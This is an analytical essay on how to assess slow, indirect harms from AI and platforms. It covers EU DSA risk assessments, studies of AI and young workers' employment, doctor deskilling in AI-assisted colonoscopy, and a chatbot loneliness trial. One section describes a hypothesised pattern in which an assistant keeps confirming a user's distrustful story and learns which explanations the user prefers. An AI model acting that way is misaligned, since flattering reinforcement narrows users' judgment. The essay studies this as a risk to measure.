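European lawmakers acted without waiting for better estimates. The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess their "systemic risks" every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) groups the risks into four categories: illegal content, fundamental rights, civic discourse and elections, and harm to minors and public well-being. For every category except illegal content, Article 34 covers "actual or foreseeable" negative effects. The companies must consider how their recommendation algorithms influence these risks. Article 35 requires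 them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them, such as changing the algorithm.

This duty goes further than any of the AI rules described earlier in requiring companies to consider slow and indirect harm. The assessment recurs, so a company can include an effect that appears in the third year in its third report. It must examine how people use its service as well as the service itself, and it cannot exclude an effect because it occurs through other people's actions. Hacker and colleagues also think that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act, because the AI Act ties the concept to the most advanced models.

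Article 34 would not have covered Myanmar, however, because it concerns risks in the EU. A platform has no duty under it to assess how its ranking may affect a country with an army like Myanmar's, even if the same engineers maintain the same algorithm in both places.

The DSA also never defines systemic risk, an omission that has drawn much of the criticism reviewed by Hacker and colleagues. Some critics fear that platforms and politicians will negotiate the meaning. The review describes work by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, who raise the deeper problem that a computer scientist, a social scientist and a lawyer can each model the same risk by legitimate methods and get incompatible answers. The UK Supreme Court refused to let two councils reach opposite conclusions about identical oil wells, but the DSA provides no measure, comparable to the carbon in a tonne of oil, that would settle a dispute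 about civic discourse.

The companies published their first reports in late 2024. A typical report rates each risk, lists the company's existing safeguards, and then gives a lower rating for the risk that remains. Civil society groups complained that the reports focused on what users post, with little on how the design of the service contributes to the risks and few figures to show that the safeguards work. Platforms must also pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. Accounting firms do much of this work, and they are better placed to confirm that a company followed a procedure than to notice a harm it overlooked.

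The European Commission has begun to judge the assessments themselves. In July 2025 it took the preliminary view that the online marketplace Temu had relied on general information about its industry instead of data about its own site. In February 2026 it took the preliminary view that TikTok had not properly assessed how features such as endless scrolling could harm the well-being of users, including children. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million for X in December 2025, had simpler grounds: misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. An inspector can check all three on a screen, which may be why that case finished first.

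Platforms could make their ratings much easier to check by publishing the results of their own experiments. In a leaked document from about 2019, an employee wrote that the company had "reasonable metrics" for telling when a ranking change was likely to cause harm, including an increase in hate speech. A report that gave the experimental results for each major change to the feed that year would be far more informative than a rating of "low" with no experiment behind it, though it would miss the part of the effect that comes through other people.

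### Could chatbots repeat the pattern?

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that AI developers are about to repeat a mistake social media companies made. Moderators judged posts one at a time, although a feed of acceptable posts can still narrow what a person sees. AI safety tests likewise mostly judge single answers. Li and colleagues use "trajectory neglect" to mean the habit of underestimating harm that depends on a long history of use.

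The main example is a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is kind, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who read only that answer would approve it. But over many sessions, the assistant may keep confirming the same story and learn which explanations the user likes, until other explanations become harder to consider.

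Li and colleagues give several reasons to expect a tighter feedback loop with chatbots than on social media. A chatbot writes a new reply to the user's latest objection, whereas a feed can only choose among existing posts. Users also tell a chatbot directly what they fear or want, which on a feed has to be inferred from clicks. If the chatbot has a memory, it can carry a wrong assumption about someone from one week to the next, or from questions about work to questions about a marriage. They present all this as a hypothesis to test, and say that repeated use may just as well help people.

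Their case for testing whole histories of use is strong and doesn't depend on the comparison with social media, which is weaker. They draw on research showing, for instance, that people who get approval for expressing outrage online express more of it later, but they don't discuss the 2020 feed trials, in which large changes to what people saw did not change their political attitudes. Anyone who argues from social media to chatbots has to take those results into account, even if interference explains some of them.

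The harm in Myanmar also depended on hateful posts spreading from user to user, website owners earning money from them, and an army being able to reach millions of people through 43 pages. A private conversation lacks these features, and a chatbot's reply normally stays with one person. Any harm from chatbot replies is more likely to resemble the case of the reassuring medical chatbot, with many people injured separately.

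Because chatbot conversations are private, the harm is harder for outsiders to see, but it should be easier to measure. When one person's conversations barely affect anyone else's, b is small, and a trial that randomises individual users measures nearly the full effect. Researchers can therefore learn more from an ordinary trial of a chatbot than from one of a feed, provided it runs for long enough.

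## AI and the jobs of young workers

Even a long trial on a chatbot's users would miss harm to people who never use it. For example, a graduate may find no opening at an accountancy firm because its existing staff now do the junior work with AI. The firm dismisses nobody and the chatbot works as intended, so there is no error to report. Economists have looked for this harm in payrolls, tax registers and unemployment claims. Most accept that young people's prospects have been worsening in the jobs most exposed to AI, but they disagree about how much of this AI caused.

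### From a capable model to a missing job

The suspected pathway starts when a model can do the tasks that firms give to beginners, such as summarising documents or fixing small bugs. Firms adopt the model, and some then hire fewer beginners, which is easier than dismissing people they have already trained. The young people who miss out earn less or start in jobs that teach them less, and long unemployment may damage their health. Years later, the same firms cannot find enough experienced staff.

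*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) suggests that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice. Beginners may therefore be the most vulnerable, since a new graduate has plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge.

The shortage of trained staff takes the longest to appear. Suppose a profession hires 10,000 trainees a year, and 40% of them become senior after eight years. If firms cut their intake by a fifth, the profession gains 800 fewer senior people a year from the ninth year on. Each firm also has a reason to leave training to others, since competitors can hire away the people it trains. Nobody has yet been able to observe this shortage or the effects on health for generative AI. The evidence so far covers adoption, hiring and pay.

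### How researchers score exposure

Researchers seldom know which firms use AI for which work, so most start from an exposure score, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could affect. The US government's O*NET database lists the tasks in each occupation. In the method that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, people or GPT-4 judge whether a language model could halve the time each task takes without lowering its quality. In the version most studies use, a task counts as 1 if the model could halve the time on its own, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is roughly the average across its tasks. For example, an occupation with 20 tasks, eight counted as 1 and six as 0.5, would score 11 out of 20, or 0.55.

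Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, average such scores over broad groups of occupations. Construction has the lowest average, at 0.07, and computer and mathematical work has the highest, at 0.74.

A score of 0.74 treats a tool that replaces a worker the same as one that makes the worker faster, and it does not account for prices, laws or customers. It therefore does not mean that 74% of programmers will lose their jobs. Anthropic publishes data that partly address these limits. The company counts how many conversations with its model Claude concern each occupation's tasks, and classifies whether users hand over the task or work on it with the model.

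### The American payroll study

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and followed employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. It opened among young workers because firms hired fewer of them, not because more young workers left or lost their jobs.

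The 19% is the fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs relative to other jobs, not the share of their jobs that AI has destroyed. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten move from the first group to the second. Exposed employment is now 90 and other employment is 110, a shortfall of 18%, but everyone still has a job. This is the interference problem again, because the comparison group absorbs some of the people who would otherwise have worked in exposed jobs. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 2%, though it grew in every older group.

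The sample also leans towards large firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in the payroll data but 2 in the survey, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The gaps were similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differed mostly in education, health and public administration. The finding is therefore fairly solid for office work but doubtful for the economy as a whole.

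The best sign that AI is involved comes from the usage data. In occupations where people hand more of their tasks to Claude, young workers' employment fell further, by about 10% for each standard deviation of automated use. The figure was 4% for workers aged 26 to 30 and under 1% for those in their forties. Use that supports workers was not associated with falling employment. An explanation based only on interest rates would not predict this pattern, although occupations that are easy to automate may also differ in other ways.

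### Comparing workers in the same firm

A bank in trouble may freeze hiring, and banks employ many people in occupations exposed to AI, so a slump in banking could look like an effect of AI. To exclude such firm-wide causes, researchers compare occupations within one firm in the same month. Suppose the bank ends up with 15% fewer young analysts and 10% fewer young security guards. Anything that affected the whole bank presumably affected both groups, so only the drop in analysts relative to guards, about 6%, could come from something specific to analysts. That could be AI, but it could also be a decision to move the analysts' work abroad.

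Earlier versions of the payroll study led with within-firm estimates, which showed a relative decline of 13% and later 16%. The August 2026 version leads with the simple comparison instead. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which summarizes the revision, explains that the within-firm estimates still point the same way but now depend more on choices in the analysis. This weakens what had been the best evidence against attributing the decline to a slump in particular firms.

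A Swedish study gives firmer evidence on this point. According to the economics site ProMarket, by the first half of 2025 employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers, with a confidence interval from 4.9% to 5.8%. Nearly all of the decline came from lower hiring, as in the United States. The decline is less than a third of the 19% found in the United States, though the two figures measure slightly different things and cover periods that end a year apart.

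### Denmark's adopters and non-adopters

Neither study could observe which firms had adopted AI, but Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers about it for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. With Denmark's statistics office, they invited 115,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to each of two surveys, in late 2023 and late 2024. About 25,000 responded each time, and the 2024 responses covered some 7,000 workplaces. Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation.

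Chatbots were widely adopted, and about 43% of employers encouraged staff to use them, while only 6% banned them. Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes among adopters and non-adopters since November 2022. They found no difference in earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects above 2%. Even people who used chatbots daily, or said they saved more than an hour a day, earned no more than they otherwise would have. Most users put the time they saved into other tasks.

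Young people's employment also declined in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but no more steeply at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Young workers' share of employment fell by roughly 0.6 percentage points, from about 8%. Encouragement lowered the share by at most a third of a point at the 43% of workplaces that encouraged chatbots, or 0.14 points across all workplaces. Adoption by employers could therefore explain less than a quarter of the decline, and quite possibly none of it.

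This is the best evidence against the alarming reading of the American figures, but it has gaps. The records end in December 2024, before the most recent gains in what AI can do. The comparison between firms is also imperfect, because 41% of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to promote them. And comparing firms misses any effect common to all of them, which economists call the "missing intercept". If customers write their own advertisements with AI, for example, every marketing agency loses work, whether or not it uses AI.

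Humlum and Vestergaard think the missing piece is small, partly because 99.5% of non-users reported no effect on their earnings. However, the survey sampled only people who already had a job in one of the 11 occupations, so it could not include, for example, a graduate who had failed to get into marketing.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2026) reports a different result from the Danish study of firms. Junior employment fell relative to senior employment in American firms that adopted AI, mainly through slower hiring. The researchers counted firms as adopters if they advertised for workers with AI skills. A firm that recruits specialists to build AI into its work has probably gone further in adopting AI than one that tells its staff to try a chatbot, so both results may be right for the firms studied.

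### Interest rates, over-hiring and tax

The US central bank began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Economists at Google argue that the rate rises explain the slump in entry-level jobs better than AI does, in a paper summarised in Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Google sells AI and so has an interest in the answer, but researchers elsewhere have found similar timing.

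Using monthly unemployment insurance claims up to October 2025, Frank and colleagues found that the risk of unemployment in AI-exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT came out. Once they allowed exposed occupations to react more strongly to interest rates, accounting for the period after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. Claims are a poor measure of harm to beginners, because someone who has never had a job usually can't claim. But Frank and colleagues also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles and found that, even before ChatGPT came out, graduates from 2021 onwards were entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates.

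Brynjolfsson and colleagues address the rival explanations partly by adjusting their estimates for them. The table gives their estimates of how far employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026.

| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
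| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make no difference in the table, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall. However, the measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher borrowing costs affected software companies. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a study for the US Census Bureau, used government records instead and estimated that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline in exposed industries.

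Tucker also found that hiring dropped as soon as ChatGPT appeared, and that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell by 12% over the next ten quarters. The timing of the hiring drop fits badly with a slump that began in early 2022, but it also fits badly with AI as the cause, because few firms could have reorganised their junior work around a chatbot within weeks of its release.

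A second rival explanation, that technology firms over-hired during the pandemic and then cut back, accounts for only part of the decline in exposed occupations. The payroll estimate barely changes when computer occupations are left out, and shrinks only slightly without technology firms. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others by mid-2020, lost that lead by late 2022, and have since fallen about 17 points below their 2018–2019 level. The end of the hiring boom explains the loss of the lead but not the fall since then.

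A tax change could have had a similar effect. From 2022, American firms could no longer deduct the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they paid for it. The same tests that exclude technology firms and computer occupations count against this explanation. So does the fact that the gap has widened since Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025.

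Education is the hardest of these to dismiss, because adjusting for it halves the gap. If something else harmed young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller figure is the better estimate. But if AI harms graduates because it can do what degrees teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect being measured. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range, which seems right.

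The newest data on graduates are less alarming. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking. But a would-be analyst working in a café counts as employed, so this result is compatible with a large gap in jobs exposed to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen for young people without degrees, and takes this as a sign that AI is not the main cause. That is reasonable but not decisive, because graduates who take café jobs leave fewer of them for people without degrees.

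Together, the studies suggest that AI explains little of what happened to young workers' jobs in 2022 and probably a growing part of what has happened since, mainly in office work. I would not put a percentage on AI's share.

### The forecast that 47% of jobs were at risk

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation. They and a group of machine learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on nine features of those occupations, such as the dexterity, originality or persuasion they require, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They counted anything above 70% as high risk. They thought computers might be able to do these jobs within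 perhaps a decade or two, but did not try to predict how many would disappear.

Many readers took the 47% as a forecast of job losses anyway, and as a forecast it has done badly. American employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and nearly 160 million in 2025. Accountants and auditors were given a 94% probability of automation, but the country employed more of them ten years later. The ranking of occupations had some value, since telemarketing, at 99%, lost more than half its jobs. But the estimate gave no firm date or number of job losses, so it could hardly be proved wrong, like the vague predictions in the environmental audits.

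To forecast job losses from exposure, an assessor also needs to estimate how many firms will adopt AI, how much of the saved time they will use to cut jobs, and how demand will change. Suppose AI could save half the working time in 1,000 junior jobs. If 40% of firms adopt it and use a third of the time saved to employ fewer people, about 67 jobs go. If the service becomes cheaper and customers order 5% more of it, the remaining 933 jobs grow to about 980, a net loss of 2%. With full adoption, all the saved time taken as job cuts, and no new demand, the loss would be 50%. These figures are invented, but the spread between them is realistic.

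### Inputs that go out of date within a year

That first number also changes quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients once paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) reported that the best agent managed 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. An assessor who concluded in late 2025 that freelancers had little to fear for the moment would have used the best figure available, but thirteen months later that figure had risen about 16-fold.

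Like an exposure score, a success rate on projects does not forecast job loss, because clients still have to find, trust and pay for the agent. But it shows how much a null result can depend on its date. The Danish records stop in December 2024, ten months before the 2.5% result, so they are good evidence about the chatbots of that time but weak evidence about agents that can finish whole projects.

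The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. For jobs, frequent measurement eases the dilemma a little. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a public dashboard where the payroll study's team now updates its comparison every month. An assessment could specify how large a gap in that comparison would trigger a review, instead of relying on a forecast made at launch.

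### Why one developer can't assess this harm alone

The EU's Code of Practice suggests economic security as a risk that a model developer might choose to assess. Suppose five companies sell equally good models, each to a fifth of the market, and the firms that use them together hire 10,000 fewer beginners a year. If one developer withdrew its model, its customers would switch to the other four and hire no more beginners than before. Measured against that counterfactual, the developer's own effect is close to zero. The other four can truthfully report the same, so the five assessments, though each is correct, together account for almost none of the 10,000 lost hires.

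The developer could instead accept responsibility for a share of the total equal to its market share, which comes to 2,000 beginners. That is fairer, but somebody still has to estimate the total. No supplier can do so from its own records, because the total depends on what thousands of employers would have done without any of the five products. The estimate has to cover a whole sector or country.

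Some of the harm may not be attributable to any particular product, because employers may hold back from hiring when they expect better models next year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and employers who believe such a forecast could help make it true by hiring less. The little evidence available suggests otherwise. In a randomised experiment that Frank and colleagues cite, employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans to match.

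Developers still hold information that nobody else has. The payroll study used Anthropic's data to distinguish uses of AI that automate work from uses that support workers, which no exposure score could have done. Anthropic's figures on usage by state show that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most. But Humlum and Vestergaard point out that usage data from AI companies omit the use of competitors' products and people who don't use AI, and are not linked to pay or employment records.

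A statistics agency could link firms' AI use to their hiring. The Stanford researchers can't tell which employers use AI because ADP's records don't show firms' names. If developers gave the agency a confidential list of their business customers, with the amount and type of use each month, it could match the list to payroll records and compare hiring before and after each firm adopted AI. The agency would need lists from most of the large suppliers, because with only one developer's list it would wrongly count competitors' customers as non-adopters. It would still miss employees who use a personal account at work, as many of the Danish workers may have done.

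## Loss of skill among doctors and dependence on chatbots

AI may also harm people who keep their jobs, if working with it gradually erodes their ability to work without it. Gradual harms like this can occur without any single output being wrong. Software can correctly mark every growth in a patient's bowel while the doctor starts to look less carefully, and a chatbot can answer every message kindly while its user sees less of other people. The evidence is better for doctors than for chatbot users because hospitals were already counting what doctors found.

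### Colonoscopies at four Polish centres

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer if nobody removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. Detection software analyses the video as the doctor works and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth.

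In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that installed AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change, while the doctors got used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

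The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who expect an alert become less attentive, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when the software was on. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a milder explanation. If the software reliably spots growths, doctors may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding how to handle what they see. That becomes unsafe only if the hospital lets their unaided skill decline too far.

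With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 procedures. That was about three points higher than the 22.4% found without it in the same months, and in an ordinary trial this difference would be the software's estimated benefit. It was also about three points lower than the rate before the software arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. This is another case of interference, because working with AI may have changed the doctors who examined the comparison group.

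### What else changed that winter

On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the busier schedule might have tired the doctors or left them less time. But these figures leave out the screening procedures the doctors had stopped doing, so their total workload may have grown much less.

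The change in patients is a more serious problem, since people who had been on a waiting list may be less likely to have adenomas than those the centres saw first. The later patients had a median age of 59, compared with 62 for the earlier ones, and age was the strongest predictor of adenomas in the study. But more of the later patients were men, who have adenomas more often. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over, and they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come.

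Chance probably contributed to the fall too. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, fell the most, by 12 points, and an unusually good quarter tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. A comparison group of similar centres without the software would have helped with all these problems, because those centres would have gone through the same suspension. If their detection rate had fallen by two points that winter, AI could explain at most about four points of the six-point overall fall.

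Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. The difference doesn't matter to the patient being examined, but a hospital can probably reverse a changed habit more easily than a lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues had argued that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI, but the same reasoning makes a rapid loss of skill through AI less likely too. Budzyń and colleagues described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials in a reply printed with the letter from van de Sande and colleagues.

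### Later results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma.

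| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, a drop as large as the one in Poland falls just outside the range consistent with the data. The inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each procedure, because the three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did few procedures in the last phase.

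Both studies could still be right. The Polish doctors were using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change, so the doctors there may mostly have missed small growths that the Norwegian measure would have left out. The experienced Norwegians found no more with the AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill.

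The Japanese study is closer to the Polish one in this respect, because doctors kept using AI in some procedures but not others. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 patients from three years at a centre that installed the software in half its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline. However, doctors improve with practice, and over three years that improvement could hide a modest loss of skill.

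In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) point out a different possible harm in the same data. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI but only 16 with it, in groups of equal size, which might mean that the software distracts them with trivial growths. Okumura answers in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so the two groups of patients probably differed. This explanation is more likely, because a doctor would seldom miss a tumour of that size just because the software had drawn a box elsewhere on the screen.

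Together, the three studies make a temporary or small loss more plausible than a large and lasting one, but they cover only one task. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

### From missed adenomas to cancer

A lower detection rate matters only if it leads to more cancer. Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, used records of 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 American specialists. Each additional percentage point in a doctor's detection rate went with a 3% lower risk that a patient would develop bowel cancer between six months and ten years later. For a fall of six points, the calculation runs the other way:

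relative risk = 1 ÷ 0.97⁶ ≈ 1.20

So if AI caused the Polish fall in detection, the fall lasted and nobody corrected it, it would imply about 20% more cancers among patients whom the doctors examined without AI. This figure is sensitive to whether AI caused the fall and to how detection relates to cancer.

| Assumption | Fall that counts | Increase in cancer risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI caused the whole fall | 6 points | 20% |
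| AI caused half of it | 3 points | 10% |
| Only the part below a detection rate of 26% matters | 3.6 points | 12% |
| The true fall was at the low end of the confidence interval | 1.6 points | 5% |
| The true fall was at the high end | 10.5 points | 38% |

The 26% threshold comes from Poland's own screening programme. Pilonis, Spychalski and colleagues (2025), in *Adenoma Detection Rates by Physicians and Subsequent Colorectal Cancer Risk*, followed 485,615 patients of 789 doctors. When doctors who started below 26% improved, their patients had fewer cancers, but improvement above that level made no detectable difference. Corley and colleagues had found no such threshold. Applying the 26% threshold to an average is crude, because some of the 19 doctors were well above it and others well below.

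The link to cancer may not be fully causal either. Corley and colleagues compared different doctors, and note that those who find fewer adenomas may also remove them less completely. A careful doctor who becomes a little less watchful because of AI doesn't necessarily get worse at removing the adenomas she finds. The unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland is another reason to think 20% is too high, because advanced adenomas are the most likely to become cancer.

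The Norwegian results suggest that the loss fades when doctors stop using the software. If so, it would affect only patients examined without AI while the doctors are still using it on others. Centres that alternate between examinations with and without AI, like the Polish ones, would have many such patients, while centres that always use AI would have them only when the system fails.

The third condition is that nobody corrects the fall in detection. Half the cancers in the American study appeared more than 39 months after the colonoscopy, and Dutch data link low detection to cancers more than four years later, according to GI & Hepatology News' *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate*. A hospital that tracks its detection rate could notice a fall within months and retrain its doctors, but this would not help patients they had already examined unless the hospital called those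 patients back early.

Even the full 20% increase would add only a small risk for each patient. Among patients of the middle fifth of the American doctors, about 8 in 10,000 developed such a cancer each year, so a 20% increase would add 16 cancers per 10,000 patients over ten years. Among Polish screening patients whose doctors had a detection rate of 26%, fewer than 3 in 10,000 developed one each year, so the same increase would add about 5 over ten years.

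### The gain while the AI is on

An assessor has to weigh this possible loss against the gain in detection from the software. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients. The software that the Polish centres used raised the detection rate by a relative 26%. Starting from 28.4%, that would bring the rate to nearly 36% and, by the same arithmetic as before, lower cancer risk by about 20%. If a centre gained this much with AI and lost six percentage points without it, its overall detection rate would rise as long as it used AI in more than about 45% of procedures.

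In Poland, the rate with AI was 25.3%, well below 36%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials overstate the benefit because doctors who have become used to AI also examine the patients in the comparison group. A 26% gain on the reduced rate of 22.4% gives 28.2%, which is almost the same as the Polish doctors' rate before they started using AI. This explanation remains a hypothesis, because whether it applies to other trials depends on how long their doctors had used the software.

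The additional adenomas may also be worth less than those a careful doctor finds unaided. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial, most of the extra adenomas found with AI were tiny, and doctors found about as many advanced ones without it. Henry and East think the detection rate predicts cancer mainly because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. Software that helps doctors find more tiny adenomas raises the rate without making the inspection more thorough. If the loss comes from less careful inspection, the 3% rule may therefore exaggerate the gain more than the loss.

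Direct evidence on cancer is weak. HMP Global's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* (2026) reports that 0.11% of American patients from 2022–2025 developed bowel cancer 6 to 36 months after a colonoscopy, compared with 0.21% of those from 2015–2019. But the researchers compared two periods, not patients examined with and without AI. The later patients also had less time to develop cancer, since those examined in 2025 had not reached 36 months by May 2026. The records show adenomas in only 3.6% of the later procedures, so the records must miss most adenomas.

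### A four-week trial of chatbot use

Researchers have no equivalent of the detection rate for chatbot users, so they mostly ask users how they feel. In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI, led by Cathy Mengying Fang, ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people, who sent more than 300,000 messages. They divided participants into nine groups of about 109, each assigned one mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

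At first the voice versions seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text did, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence. So a designer who looked at only one of these outcomes might discourage or encourage personal conversations, depending on which one it was.

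People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end, whichever version they had. This result sounds the most alarming, but it did not come from the randomised comparison. People chose how long to spend with the chatbot, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. For example, if 200 of 1,000 users are lonely at the start, and 40% of the lonely users but only 10% of the others become heavy users, then half the heavy users are lonely, compared with 14% of the light users, even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would remove this difference, but it would not remove the effect of later events, such as a divorce in the second week that makes someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to the chatbot.

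Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can show whether one version is worse than another, but not whether any version is worse than no chatbot. Four weeks is also short for a harm that may depend on months of conversation. To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to include a group with no chatbot and randomly vary how much everyone else uses one, for example by giving some people a daily time limit.

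### Testing people without the tool

Pre-release tests measure a system's output, and both the Polish software and a friendly chatbot could pass them easily. These tests can't show how well doctors work without the software after three months of using it, because no doctor has used it that long yet. Evaluators have to assess users later, without the tool, and compare them with similar people who never had it.

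Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI off. In The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk give doctors similar advice on monitoring. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided procedures before introducing AI and another 820 after. A single doctor would take far too long to do that many, so hospitals would have to pool their results. A group of ten hospitals could also randomly choose five to get the software first and use the other five for comparison.

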